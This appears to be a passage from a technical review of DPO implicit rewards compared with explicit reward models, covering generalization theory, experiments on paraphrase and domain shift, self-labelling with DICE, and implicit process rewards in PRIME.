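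Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles to test whether real training finds such a reward. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Computer scientists widely believe that finding one is much harder than checking one. Each prompt described a network of ten points, and the two responses listed the points in different orders, only one of which formed a valid cycle. The researchers trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 such pairs and tested it on 200 more, with three random seeds.

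Both rewards ordered every training pair correctly. On the test pairs, the implicit reward reached 99.3% accuracy and the explicit reward 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward generated one response to each training and test prompt, and none contained a valid cycle. Other network sizes, learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

The policy may have learned something about generating cycles even though it had no successes in 1,200 attempts per seed. A random ordering of ten points follows a given cycle about once in 180,000 tries, so a policy a hundred times better than chance could easily have produced none. But it was clearly not a useful generator, even though its reward was almost perfectly accurate.

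Hamiltonian cycles are probably an easy case for an implicit reward. An invalid ordering always contains at least one step between points that aren't directly connected, and the model can lower the probability of the token where that step occurs. Faults in a summary may depend on the whole text and be harder to express token by token. The test therefore shows that an implicit reward can learn to verify without learning to generate, but not that this is equally easy for every task. Theorem 1 doesn't show this either, because it proves that a suitable policy exists, whereas Swamy and colleagues' claim is about how much data it takes to find one.

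Generation-verification gaps may still explain why models trained with RLHF outperform those trained with DPO. People use a DPO-trained model to write good answers, and the Hamiltonian model could not generate a single correct answer even though it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones very accurately. Razin and colleagues accept this possible explanation and deny only that such gaps explain the lower accuracy of implicit rewards.

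### How one training step changes each reward

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in generalization to how training on a single preference pair changes each reward. They assume that training changes only the final layer, so the network's hidden vectors stay fixed.

For an explicit reward model, the final layer is the vector $\mathbf{u}$, and the reward is $\langle\mathbf{u},\mathbf{h}_{x,y}\rangle$. The gradient of the loss on a training pair is $-g\,(\mathbf{h}_{x,y_w}-\mathbf{h}_{x,y_l})$, where $g=\sigma(-m)$ and $m$ is the reward margin. A step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the reward of any other prompt and response $(\bar x,\bar y)$ by

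$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\,\langle \mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y},\ \mathbf{h}_{x,y_w}-\mathbf{h}_{x,y_l}\rangle$$

The reward for a new response rises if its hidden vector is more closely aligned with the chosen response's vector than with the rejected one's. Wording affects the reward only through these vectors. Hidden vectors in language models tend to reflect meaning, so the reward for a paraphrase of the chosen response should rise too.

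For an implicit reward, the final layer contains a vector $\mathbf{W}_z$ for every token $z$. In the simplest case, each response is one token, and the log-probability of token $z$ is $\langle\mathbf{W}_z,\mathbf{h}_x\rangle$ minus a normalizing term that is the same for every token. This term cancels when the loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's. The gradient step then adds $\eta g\beta\,\mathbf{h}_x$ to the chosen token's vector, subtracts the same amount from the rejected token's vector, and leaves every other token's vector unchanged.

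Suppose the model has four possible answers and trains on a pair in which "Yes" is preferred to "No". For the explicit model, suppose the hidden vector is a single number measuring how strongly the response agrees: 1 for "Yes", 0.9 for "Certainly", −0.8 for "Nope" and −1 for "No". For the implicit reward, let the prompt's hidden vector have length 1. The table gives the change in each reward, in units of $\eta g$ for the explicit model and $\eta g\beta^2$ for the implicit one.

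| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 50% | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| No (rejected) | 30% | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Certainly | 15% | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Nope | 5% | −1.6 | −0.2 |

The explicit reward model now scores "Certainly" above "Nope", although neither was in the training pair. The implicit reward still gives them equal scores, because both fell by the same amount, and they fell only because probabilities must sum to one.

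For longer responses, the change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. Up to terms of order $\eta^2$, it is

$$\Delta\hat r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,j}\rho_{k,j}(y_w)\langle\mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\mathbf{h}_{x,y_{w,<j}}\rangle-\sum_{k,j}\rho_{k,j}(y_l)\langle\mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\mathbf{h}_{x,y_{l,<j}}\rangle\Big]$$

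Each product of hidden vectors now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens at the two positions. For a training response $v$,

$$\rho_{k,j}(v)=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=v_j]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<j})-\pi(v_j\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_z\pi(z\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(z\mid x,v_{<j})$$

When the two tokens match, $\rho$ is positive, and similarity to the chosen response raises the reward, as in an explicit model. When they differ, $\rho$ can be negative. This tends to happen when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as we would expect of synonyms. In the four-answer example, $\rho$ is 0.365 for "Yes" compared with itself and −0.285 for "Certainly" compared with "Yes". Training on a good answer can therefore lower the reward for its paraphrase.

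### Unseen words and unseen prompts

Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues formalizes the one-token case. It assumes that hidden vectors stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both kinds of reward can fit the training set perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appeared as responses in training. Both rewards then reach 100% accuracy on the training set, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50% throughout training, because every test pair remains a tie and ties count as half correct.

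The theorem shows that the explicit model's weight vector converges in direction to the one that separates the training set's chosen and rejected hidden vectors by the widest margin. The model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this separator ranks correctly, so it does well only if the hidden vectors of good and bad responses differ in a consistent way.

Im and Li (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion for new prompts. According to Razin and colleagues, they proved under similar conditions that an implicit reward can generalize well to unseen prompts if the responses are the same as in training. In the example, the training step moves the vectors for "Yes" and "No" apart along $\mathbf{h}_x$, so the gap between their rewards also widens for any new prompt whose hidden vector points in a similar direction. An implicit reward can thus transfer a preference between familiar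 answers to new questions, but in this setting training provides no information about unfamiliar answers.

Fixing the hidden vectors is a strong assumption. *Unintentional Unalignment* analyzes training that moves the hidden vector as well as the token vectors. Unseen tokens then gain or lose probability depending on how well their own vectors align with the change in the hidden vector. The implicit reward may therefore generalize somewhat to a synonym even in the one-token case. For this reason, Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments.

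Their controlled test used statements from the Persona dataset that a model can agree or disagree with. The chosen responses always agreed and the rejected ones always disagreed, with four fixed wordings for each. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts and tested them on 40 more. Both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked every pair correctly when the test used the original wordings. When it used paraphrases, the explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only 2.2% correctly on training prompts and 1.9% on new ones.

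A score of 2% means the implicit reward put almost every paraphrased pair in the wrong order, which is much worse than the 50% in Theorem 2. The choice of wording may explain this. One rejected response in training was "My judgement: no", and both paraphrased chosen responses began with "My response would be". Training on the rejected response makes "My" less likely as an opening word, which lowers the reward of both paraphrases. The failure still comes from dependence on tokens, but paraphrases with a different opening might have produced a score closer to 50%.

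### Rewording and new subject matter

The larger experiment covered six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and separately on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. To create token-level shifts, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses with as little overlap in wording as possible, or translate them into French or Spanish. Of 40 paraphrases checked manually, one had changed the meaning.

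The table gives reward accuracy in percent, averaged over models, test sets and three seeds.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | In distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 51.5 |
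| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to rewording but do as well or better on new subject matter. Results on individual test sets support a more limited version of this conclusion.

| Test set | Explicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Implicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Explicit, trained on RewardMATH | Implicit, trained on RewardMATH |
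|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model on every reworded test, but it was already less accurate on the original test pairs. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both, 6.5 points for the explicit model and 6.7 for the implicit reward. Translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3. Razin and colleagues explain the original gap by treating ordinary test pairs as a mild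 token-level shift, since they resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. That is reasonable, but it means these results are consistent with the token explanation without testing it strongly.

The mathematical results are much stronger evidence. An implicit reward trained on RewardMATH ordered 97.2% of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly but only 51.5% of RewardBench's mathematical pairs. An implicit reward trained on general chat ordered 73.7% of those RewardBench pairs correctly, so the one trained on RewardMATH had evidently learned features specific to that dataset. The explicit model transferred almost perfectly. However, the two datasets contain different problems as well as different wordings, so they isolate the effect of rewording less well than the paraphrases do.

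The implicit reward's advantage under domain shift comes from two test sets, RewardBench's mathematics and code. On RewardMATH, the implicit and explicit rewards tied after training on chat. After training on mathematics, both were near or below chance on all the chat tests, with the explicit reward slightly ahead on each. The implicit reward's sensitivity to individual tokens may help with code, because a single token can introduce a bug while barely changing the hidden vector for the whole response. Razin and colleagues leave the cause of the implicit reward's successes to future work.

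Each test set has at most 200 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points on a single accuracy. The variation between seeds, usually around one point or less, doesn't include this uncertainty. Both rewards were tested on the same pairs, and the explicit model won all 18 comparisons on the original UltraFeedback test, so we can be fairly confident that it is more accurate there. The smaller gaps on the translated pairs are less certain.

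### Controls for other differences between the rewards

Unlike an explicit reward, an implicit reward also subtracts the log-probability from a reference model and uses the hidden vectors at every position in the response instead of only the last. Razin and colleagues tested both differences with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. The gap remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward and when they gave the explicit model the average of the hidden vectors at all positions, so neither difference explains the gap in this model. Swamy and colleagues found that the reference model lowered accuracy on summaries, but their implicit reward without a reference was still less accurate than the explicit model.

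Another comparison used a reward model that receives the prompt and response, followed by a question about whether the answer is correct. Its reward is the probability of "Yes" which, unlike an implicit reward, doesn't depend on how probable the response's own words are. After training on UltraFeedback, these models scored 71.4% in distribution, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift, close to the explicit models. After training on RewardMATH, they scored 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics, where implicit rewards scored 51.5%. The implicit reward's weakness thus seems to come from scoring a response by the probability of its words, not from using token probabilities in general. However, the training loss also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method.

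Razin and colleagues found that explicit models also have the advantage of separating the two responses in a pair by a larger margin, which accuracy does not measure. They took the absolute difference between the two rewards and divided it by the standard deviation of all rewards on the test set. After training on UltraFeedback, this normalized margin averaged 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit rewards in distribution. Under token-level shift, the averages were 0.98 and 0.76. Explicit models also had the larger average margin in the other four categories.

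Larger margins can make reinforcement learning easier. When all responses to a prompt have nearly the same reward, the policy gets little signal about how to change, and earlier work by some of the same researchers proved that low reward variance slows policy-gradient training. But an absolute margin is just as large when the reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. Under domain shift, explicit models trained on RewardMATH had a margin of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for implicit rewards, but they ranked only 50.5% of those pairs correctly, so the large margin would mostly help the policy learn the wrong things faster.

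### Reconciling the results with those of Lin and colleagues

These results conflict with those of Lin and colleagues in two ways. On held-out pairs from the training source, Lin and colleagues found the two rewards about equally accurate, while Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward 10.6 points less accurate on UltraFeedback. On other sources, Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward slightly less accurate, while Razin and colleagues found it 10 points more accurate under domain shift.

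The second conflict comes mostly from what the tests contained. The other sources in Lin and colleagues' main experiment differed in prompts, responses and raters, but they included no dedicated test of mathematics or code, where the implicit reward did best. A mixture dominated by changes of wording should favour the explicit model somewhat, as it did. Lin and colleagues did test reasoning on RewardBench, where the implicit reward was well ahead after training on Arena.

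In their controlled test with new prompts, the implicit reward did worse after a move from Reddit posts to news articles. News is a new subject, so we would expect the opposite if implicit rewards had a general advantage under domain shift. But the task stayed the same while the vocabulary changed, so the test could equally count as a token-level shift. The two kinds of shift overlap in real data, and no one has shown that implicit rewards have an advantage on new subjects in general.

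The amount of training data is the most plausible cause of the in-distribution conflict. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs for five epochs, while Lin and colleagues trained on far more data for one or two epochs. With few pairs, many words appear by chance in only the chosen or only the rejected responses, and a reward that depends on tokens will treat them as signs of quality. In a larger dataset, most words appear on both sides, and these chance associations tend to cancel out.

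The amount of fitting also differed. Razin and colleagues trained until the average loss was below 0.04 and training accuracy was above 99%. A loss of 0.04 on a pair corresponds to a margin of about 3.2. With their $\beta$ of 0.01, the policy must change the log-ratio between the two responses by about 320 nats to reach that margin. This is a large change for responses of at most 512 tokens, and much of it is probably specific to individual training pairs. They matched the two kinds of reward on training loss and accuracy, so the comparison was fair, but it describes rewards fitted very closely to a small dataset.

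The value of $\beta$ is a less likely cause. Lin and colleagues used 0.03. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern with values above and below their own. Those tests also covered other learning rates. The two studies also used different language models, which could account for part of the disagreement.

Shi and colleagues (2025) constructed a theoretical setting in which an explicit reward model needs fewer samples than an implicit one to learn the true reward, which is consistent with the data explanation. Razin and colleagues point out that this result depends on unusual forms of both rewards and on an estimation method designed for one particular true reward. The result shows that such an advantage can exist but does not predict its size in ordinary training.

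Swamy and colleagues also expect a separate reward model to lose its advantage with unlimited data. In their experiments, however, the online policy's win rate stayed 10 to 12 points ahead for every fraction of the dataset they tried. Win rate measures the policies, so the gap in reward accuracy could still change differently with more data. Training both kinds of reward on increasing shares of UltraFeedback, with the same models and the same amount of fitting, would show whether the 10.6-point accuracy deficit shrinks toward the parity that Lin and colleagues found.

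## Results when the implicit reward is put to use

A difference of a few points in pairwise accuracy matters only if it changes what a developer can do with the reward. Developers have used the implicit reward to label new responses for further rounds of DPO and to score the steps of mathematical solutions. For labelling, the implicit reward did worse than an explicit reward model in an experiment that trained policies on labels from each. It has helped more in mathematics, where developers can check final answers during training, but the main experiments there do not compare it with an ordinary explicit reward model trained on the same solutions.

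### Two labellers for iterative DPO

Iterative DPO alternates between collecting preference pairs and training on them. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a reward function scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs, and the updated policy generates the responses for the next round.

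Lin and colleagues ran this loop on Gemma 2B with each kind of reward as the labeller. Both rewards were learned from UltraFeedback, and both loops started from the same DPO-trained policy. The loops used a different set of prompts, with eight responses to each. The table gives the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, in percent.

| Labeller | Before DPO | After DPO | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
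|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The explicit labels added 3.8 points to the win rate after DPO, and the implicit labels added 1.0. Nearly all the improvement came in the first iteration. This result comes from one small model, and the paper doesn't report how it varies between seeds. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 12% has a standard error of about one point. The explicit model's advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

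Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the explicit model's greater robustness to new prompts and changing responses. This explanation fits the model's higher accuracy on shifted data, but they did not measure how accurately either reward labelled the responses in the loop. They also fixed both rewards before the first iteration, so the implicit reward always compared the original DPO policy with its reference, even after the policy generating the responses had changed.

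### Larger gains from self-labelling

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) got much better results from the implicit reward in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their method, DICE, starts from a DPO-trained model and samples 16 responses to each prompt. After each round, it recomputes the reward from the two most recent policies.

DICE also makes two corrections. The first subtracts a penalty for each character in a response, because the plain implicit reward tended to be higher for longer responses. Without the penalty, the chosen responses in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers set the penalty to make the two average lengths about equal. The second correction, experience replay, mixes in preference pairs from the original DPO training.

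The two baselines were continued DPO training on the original pairs and a loop in which the model, prompted as a judge, scored its own responses. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

| Further training | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 12.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Original pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
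| Model as its own judge | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

The researchers chose $\beta$ for each method by its AlpacaEval 2 results, which makes these scores somewhat optimistic. But DICE also raised scores on Arena-Hard, where a different model was the judge. Zephyr's score rose from 10.2% to 18.5%, and Llama's rose from 22.3% to 39.1%.

About half of Zephyr's first-round gain depended on the length penalty, as tests with each correction removed show.

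| Training pairs | No length penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Self-labelled only | 13.3 | 18.9 |
| Half self-labelled, half original | 15.9 | 19.0 |

Without either correction, the implicit reward improved the win rate by only 0.6 points. Lin and colleagues' loop had neither correction, and it gained 0.9 points in the first round. A preference for long responses could therefore explain much of the implicit reward's poor result in their loop. However, their explicit reward model had no length penalty either, so this explanation holds only if that model was less biased toward length than the implicit reward, and they did not report whether it was. Refreshing the reward cannot explain DICE's first-round gain, because DICE still used the reward from the original DPO training in that round.

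### How self-labelling amplifies earlier training

It may seem odd that a model can improve by training on its own labels. The closed-form optimum of the RLHF objective suggests why. Let $\pi_0$ be the DPO-trained policy and $\hat r$ its implicit reward. If the next round uses $\hat r$ as the reward, $\pi_0$ as the reference and the same $\beta$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi_1(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

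An ideal round of self-labelling thus repeats the change that DPO already made. In the worked pair, DPO cut the rejected response's lead from 20 nats to 10, so another round would cut it to zero. In the pair whose margin had the wrong sign, DPO cut the chosen response's lead from 20 nats to 17, so another round would cut it to 14.

Self-labelling therefore amplifies both what DPO learned correctly and what it got wrong. It can help if the first run moved most responses in the right direction but stopped too soon. DICE departs from this ideal because it uses only the best and worst responses, treats their labels as certain and adds a length penalty. Still, its reported limits fit this account. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three iterations, and they warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse.

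### An explicit model trained on the same data

Chen, Liu and colleagues also trained an explicit reward model from the same starting model and on the same UltraFeedback data as Zephyr. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, the explicit model's labels matched GPT-4o's 62.4% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the implicit reward and 65.6% for a public explicit model trained on 555,000 pairs.

The way the pairs were chosen favours the implicit reward, so this result may contradict Lin and colleagues less than it seems to. The pairs came from DICE's first-round preference dataset, which pairs the responses that the length-adjusted implicit reward scored highest and lowest. The implicit reward therefore usually gave the two responses very different scores, while the explicit model may have scored them similarly. A fairer test would use random pairs of Zephyr's responses, or test each reward on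 the responses it scored highest and lowest itself.

The researchers also didn't train a policy on the explicit model's labels, so the comparison doesn't show which labeller would have produced the better model. Still, the results show that self-labelling can work with quite noisy labels, since about three in ten disagreed with GPT-4o.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) chooses training data by the difference in implicit reward between the two responses in a pair. It argues that explicit reward models suffer from distributional shift, while the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy during training. But a reward that changes with the policy can still score the policy's new responses inaccurately, and Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward less accurate than explicit reward models under most distribution shifts.

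*DeDPO* (2026) applies self-labelling to image-generating diffusion models when only a few pairs have human labels. The current policy's reward margin supplies labels for the rest. The paper also considers using a pretrained vision-language model to label them instead. It leaves out reward models trained on large preference datasets because it assumes such data are scarce.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

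For math problems, an *outcome reward model* scores a complete solution, while a *process reward model* scores each step. Step scores can locate an error, but the labels for training a process reward model are expensive. A common substitute, used by Math-Shepherd, is to complete each partial solution several times and label its last step by whether the completions reach the correct answer.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from a model trained only on whether final answers are correct. They define the reward for a solution as the usual log-ratio, which is a sum over tokens. The sum over the first $t$ tokens is

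$$q_t=\beta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

and the reward for a step is the change in $q$ from its beginning to its end. They prove that

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the solution. The proof uses the fact that $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole solution. In the average, the reference model's probabilities for the ending cancel. The trained model's probabilities for all possible endings add up to one, which leaves only the ratio for the first $t$ tokens.

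The identity holds for any two language models that use the same tokens, even if neither has learned any mathematics. It guarantees that step scores are consistent with the score for the whole solution, but not that either is accurate. *rePIRL* (2026) makes a similar point about a later method that builds on these rewards and assumes that the final reward is a log-ratio that splits perfectly into rewards for each step.

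The average is also very optimistic when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the reference model would finish a partial solution with reward 1 in 1% of cases and reward 0 otherwise. The ordinary average is 0.01, but $q_t$ is 0.77 at the paper's $\beta$ of 0.05. Yuan, Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that $q_t$ lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, because a limited model may rarely find the correct endings that exist.

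Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, using DPO or one of several other losses. The implicit reward was then used to pick the best of up to 64 solutions to each of the 500 test problems in MATH-500. Each solution got the score of its lowest-scoring step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The first three columns are for 64 solutions per problem, and the last averages the results for 4, 16 and 64.

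| Method of choosing | Mistral 7B solutions | Llama 8B solutions | Llama 70B solutions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choice, one solution | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama 8B's log-probabilities, no further training | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |
| AutoPSV | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy loss | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
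| Implicit, DPO loss | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |

AutoPSV, like Math-Shepherd, generates step labels automatically. The researchers trained their own versions of both on the same data as the implicit reward, so the comparison is a fair test of ways to obtain step scores. Math-Shepherd also needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward being implicit, because the explicit outcome models, which averaged 46.6% to 46.9%, were trained on different data.

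Llama's log-probabilities, a baseline that requires no further training, did about as well as AutoPSV and came within 1.2 points of the DPO-trained reward on the 70B model's solutions. The trained reward helped Mistral most, raising its accuracy from 18.4% to 28.8%.

DPO training produced the best implicit reward but also the model that was worst at solving problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 45.2% of the problems in MATH-500 before this training and 25.8% after it. KTO, a loss that uses unpaired responses, produced the weakest implicit reward but raised the model's own accuracy to 46.6%. The DPO model's implicit reward was useful here because it was used to choose among solutions that other models had written.

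### Updating the reward during reinforcement learning

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses these step scores to train a policy. In its method, PRIME, the policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker labels each outcome right or wrong. A separate language model, which starts as a copy of the policy, trains on these labels and supplies a reward for every token. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the token rewards and the labels combined.

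The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240 steps, for four reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

PRIME improved all four, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size in any one run. These gains measure the implicit reward's contribution better than the paper's reported improvement of 16.7 points over the fine-tuned model, which also includes the effect of the outcome rewards. Each step took 28% longer with PRIME than with RLOO alone, but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, which roughly halved the total time.

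It is less clear that the gain comes from giving credit to the right steps. In the simplest version, the training signal for token $t$ is

$$A_t=r_o(y)+\sum_{s\ge t}\hat r(y_s)=r_o(y)+\hat r(x,y)-q_{t-1}$$

where $r_o$ is the checker's verdict. The last term depends only on earlier tokens, so it can reduce noise but does not change the expected update. On average, the policy therefore learns to maximize the verdict plus the implicit reward for the whole solution. Cui and colleagues describe the token rewards as a form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee requires the potential, here $q$, to have the same value at the end of every solution, but its final value is the implicit reward itself. Errors in that reward can therefore change which policy is best.

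One of their experiments used the implicit model only for the $-q_{t-1}$ term and left out the whole-solution reward. Average accuracy was 36.6%, compared with 37.8% for the full method and 35.8% when a conventional value model with a linear layer supplied that term instead. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment also compares the implicit and linear-layer models only as baselines for reducing noise, so it does not show how well an explicit reward model would work as the source of token rewards.

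PRIME tests whether the implicit reward needs updating as the policy changes. Cui and colleagues first trained an implicit reward model on 500,000 additional solutions and then kept it fixed while they trained the policy. At first it was highly accurate at telling the policy's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but its accuracy fell during training. When they updated the same model on the policy's new solutions, its accuracy rose and the policy improved more. A reward model that started from the fine-tuned policy, with no prior reward training, did even better.

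*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents that take a series of actions. It notes that PRIME works only for tasks with binary outcomes. The paper's reward model learns from pairs of action sequences with a DPO-style loss and uses the previous policy as the reference, so the reference changes during training too.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method that uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum. Its rationale is that summing imperfect step rewards accumulates their errors and lets the policy exploit steps with undeservedly high scores. This problem affects process rewards in general. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls many of them "implicit" simply because they need no step labels, even if they do not use log-ratios.

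### Conditions for relying on the implicit reward

The implicit reward has worked best with familiar kinds of prompts, regular updates and a way to check answers. Only the benefit of updates has been tested directly.

Familiar prompts seem to help, but this is inferred from comparing different studies. DICE used prompts from its original preference data and gained far more than Lin and colleagues' loop, which used new ones, but DICE also had larger models and a length penalty. Familiar responses may matter less than familiar tasks. Yuan, Li and colleagues trained their reward on solutions by Llama 8B, yet it also worked well for choosing among solutions by Mistral 7B and Llama 70B to the same general kind of problem.

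The evidence for updating the reward comes from PRIME, where each update includes new verdicts from the checker. DICE updates its reward with a mixture of self-labelled and original pairs, half of each for Zephyr. Its second round improved the win rate by another 1.7 points for Zephyr and 2.5 for Llama, but the main experiments have no matching run with a fixed reward. These updates keep the reward current but add no outside judgments of the policy's new responses.

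The need for checkable answers is also an inference. PRIME uses the checker's results both to retrain the implicit reward and as a direct part of the policy's training signal, so the policy never relies on the implicit reward alone. Open-ended chat has no such checker, so a developer who wants to catch the implicit reward's errors needs new judgments from humans or a separate model.
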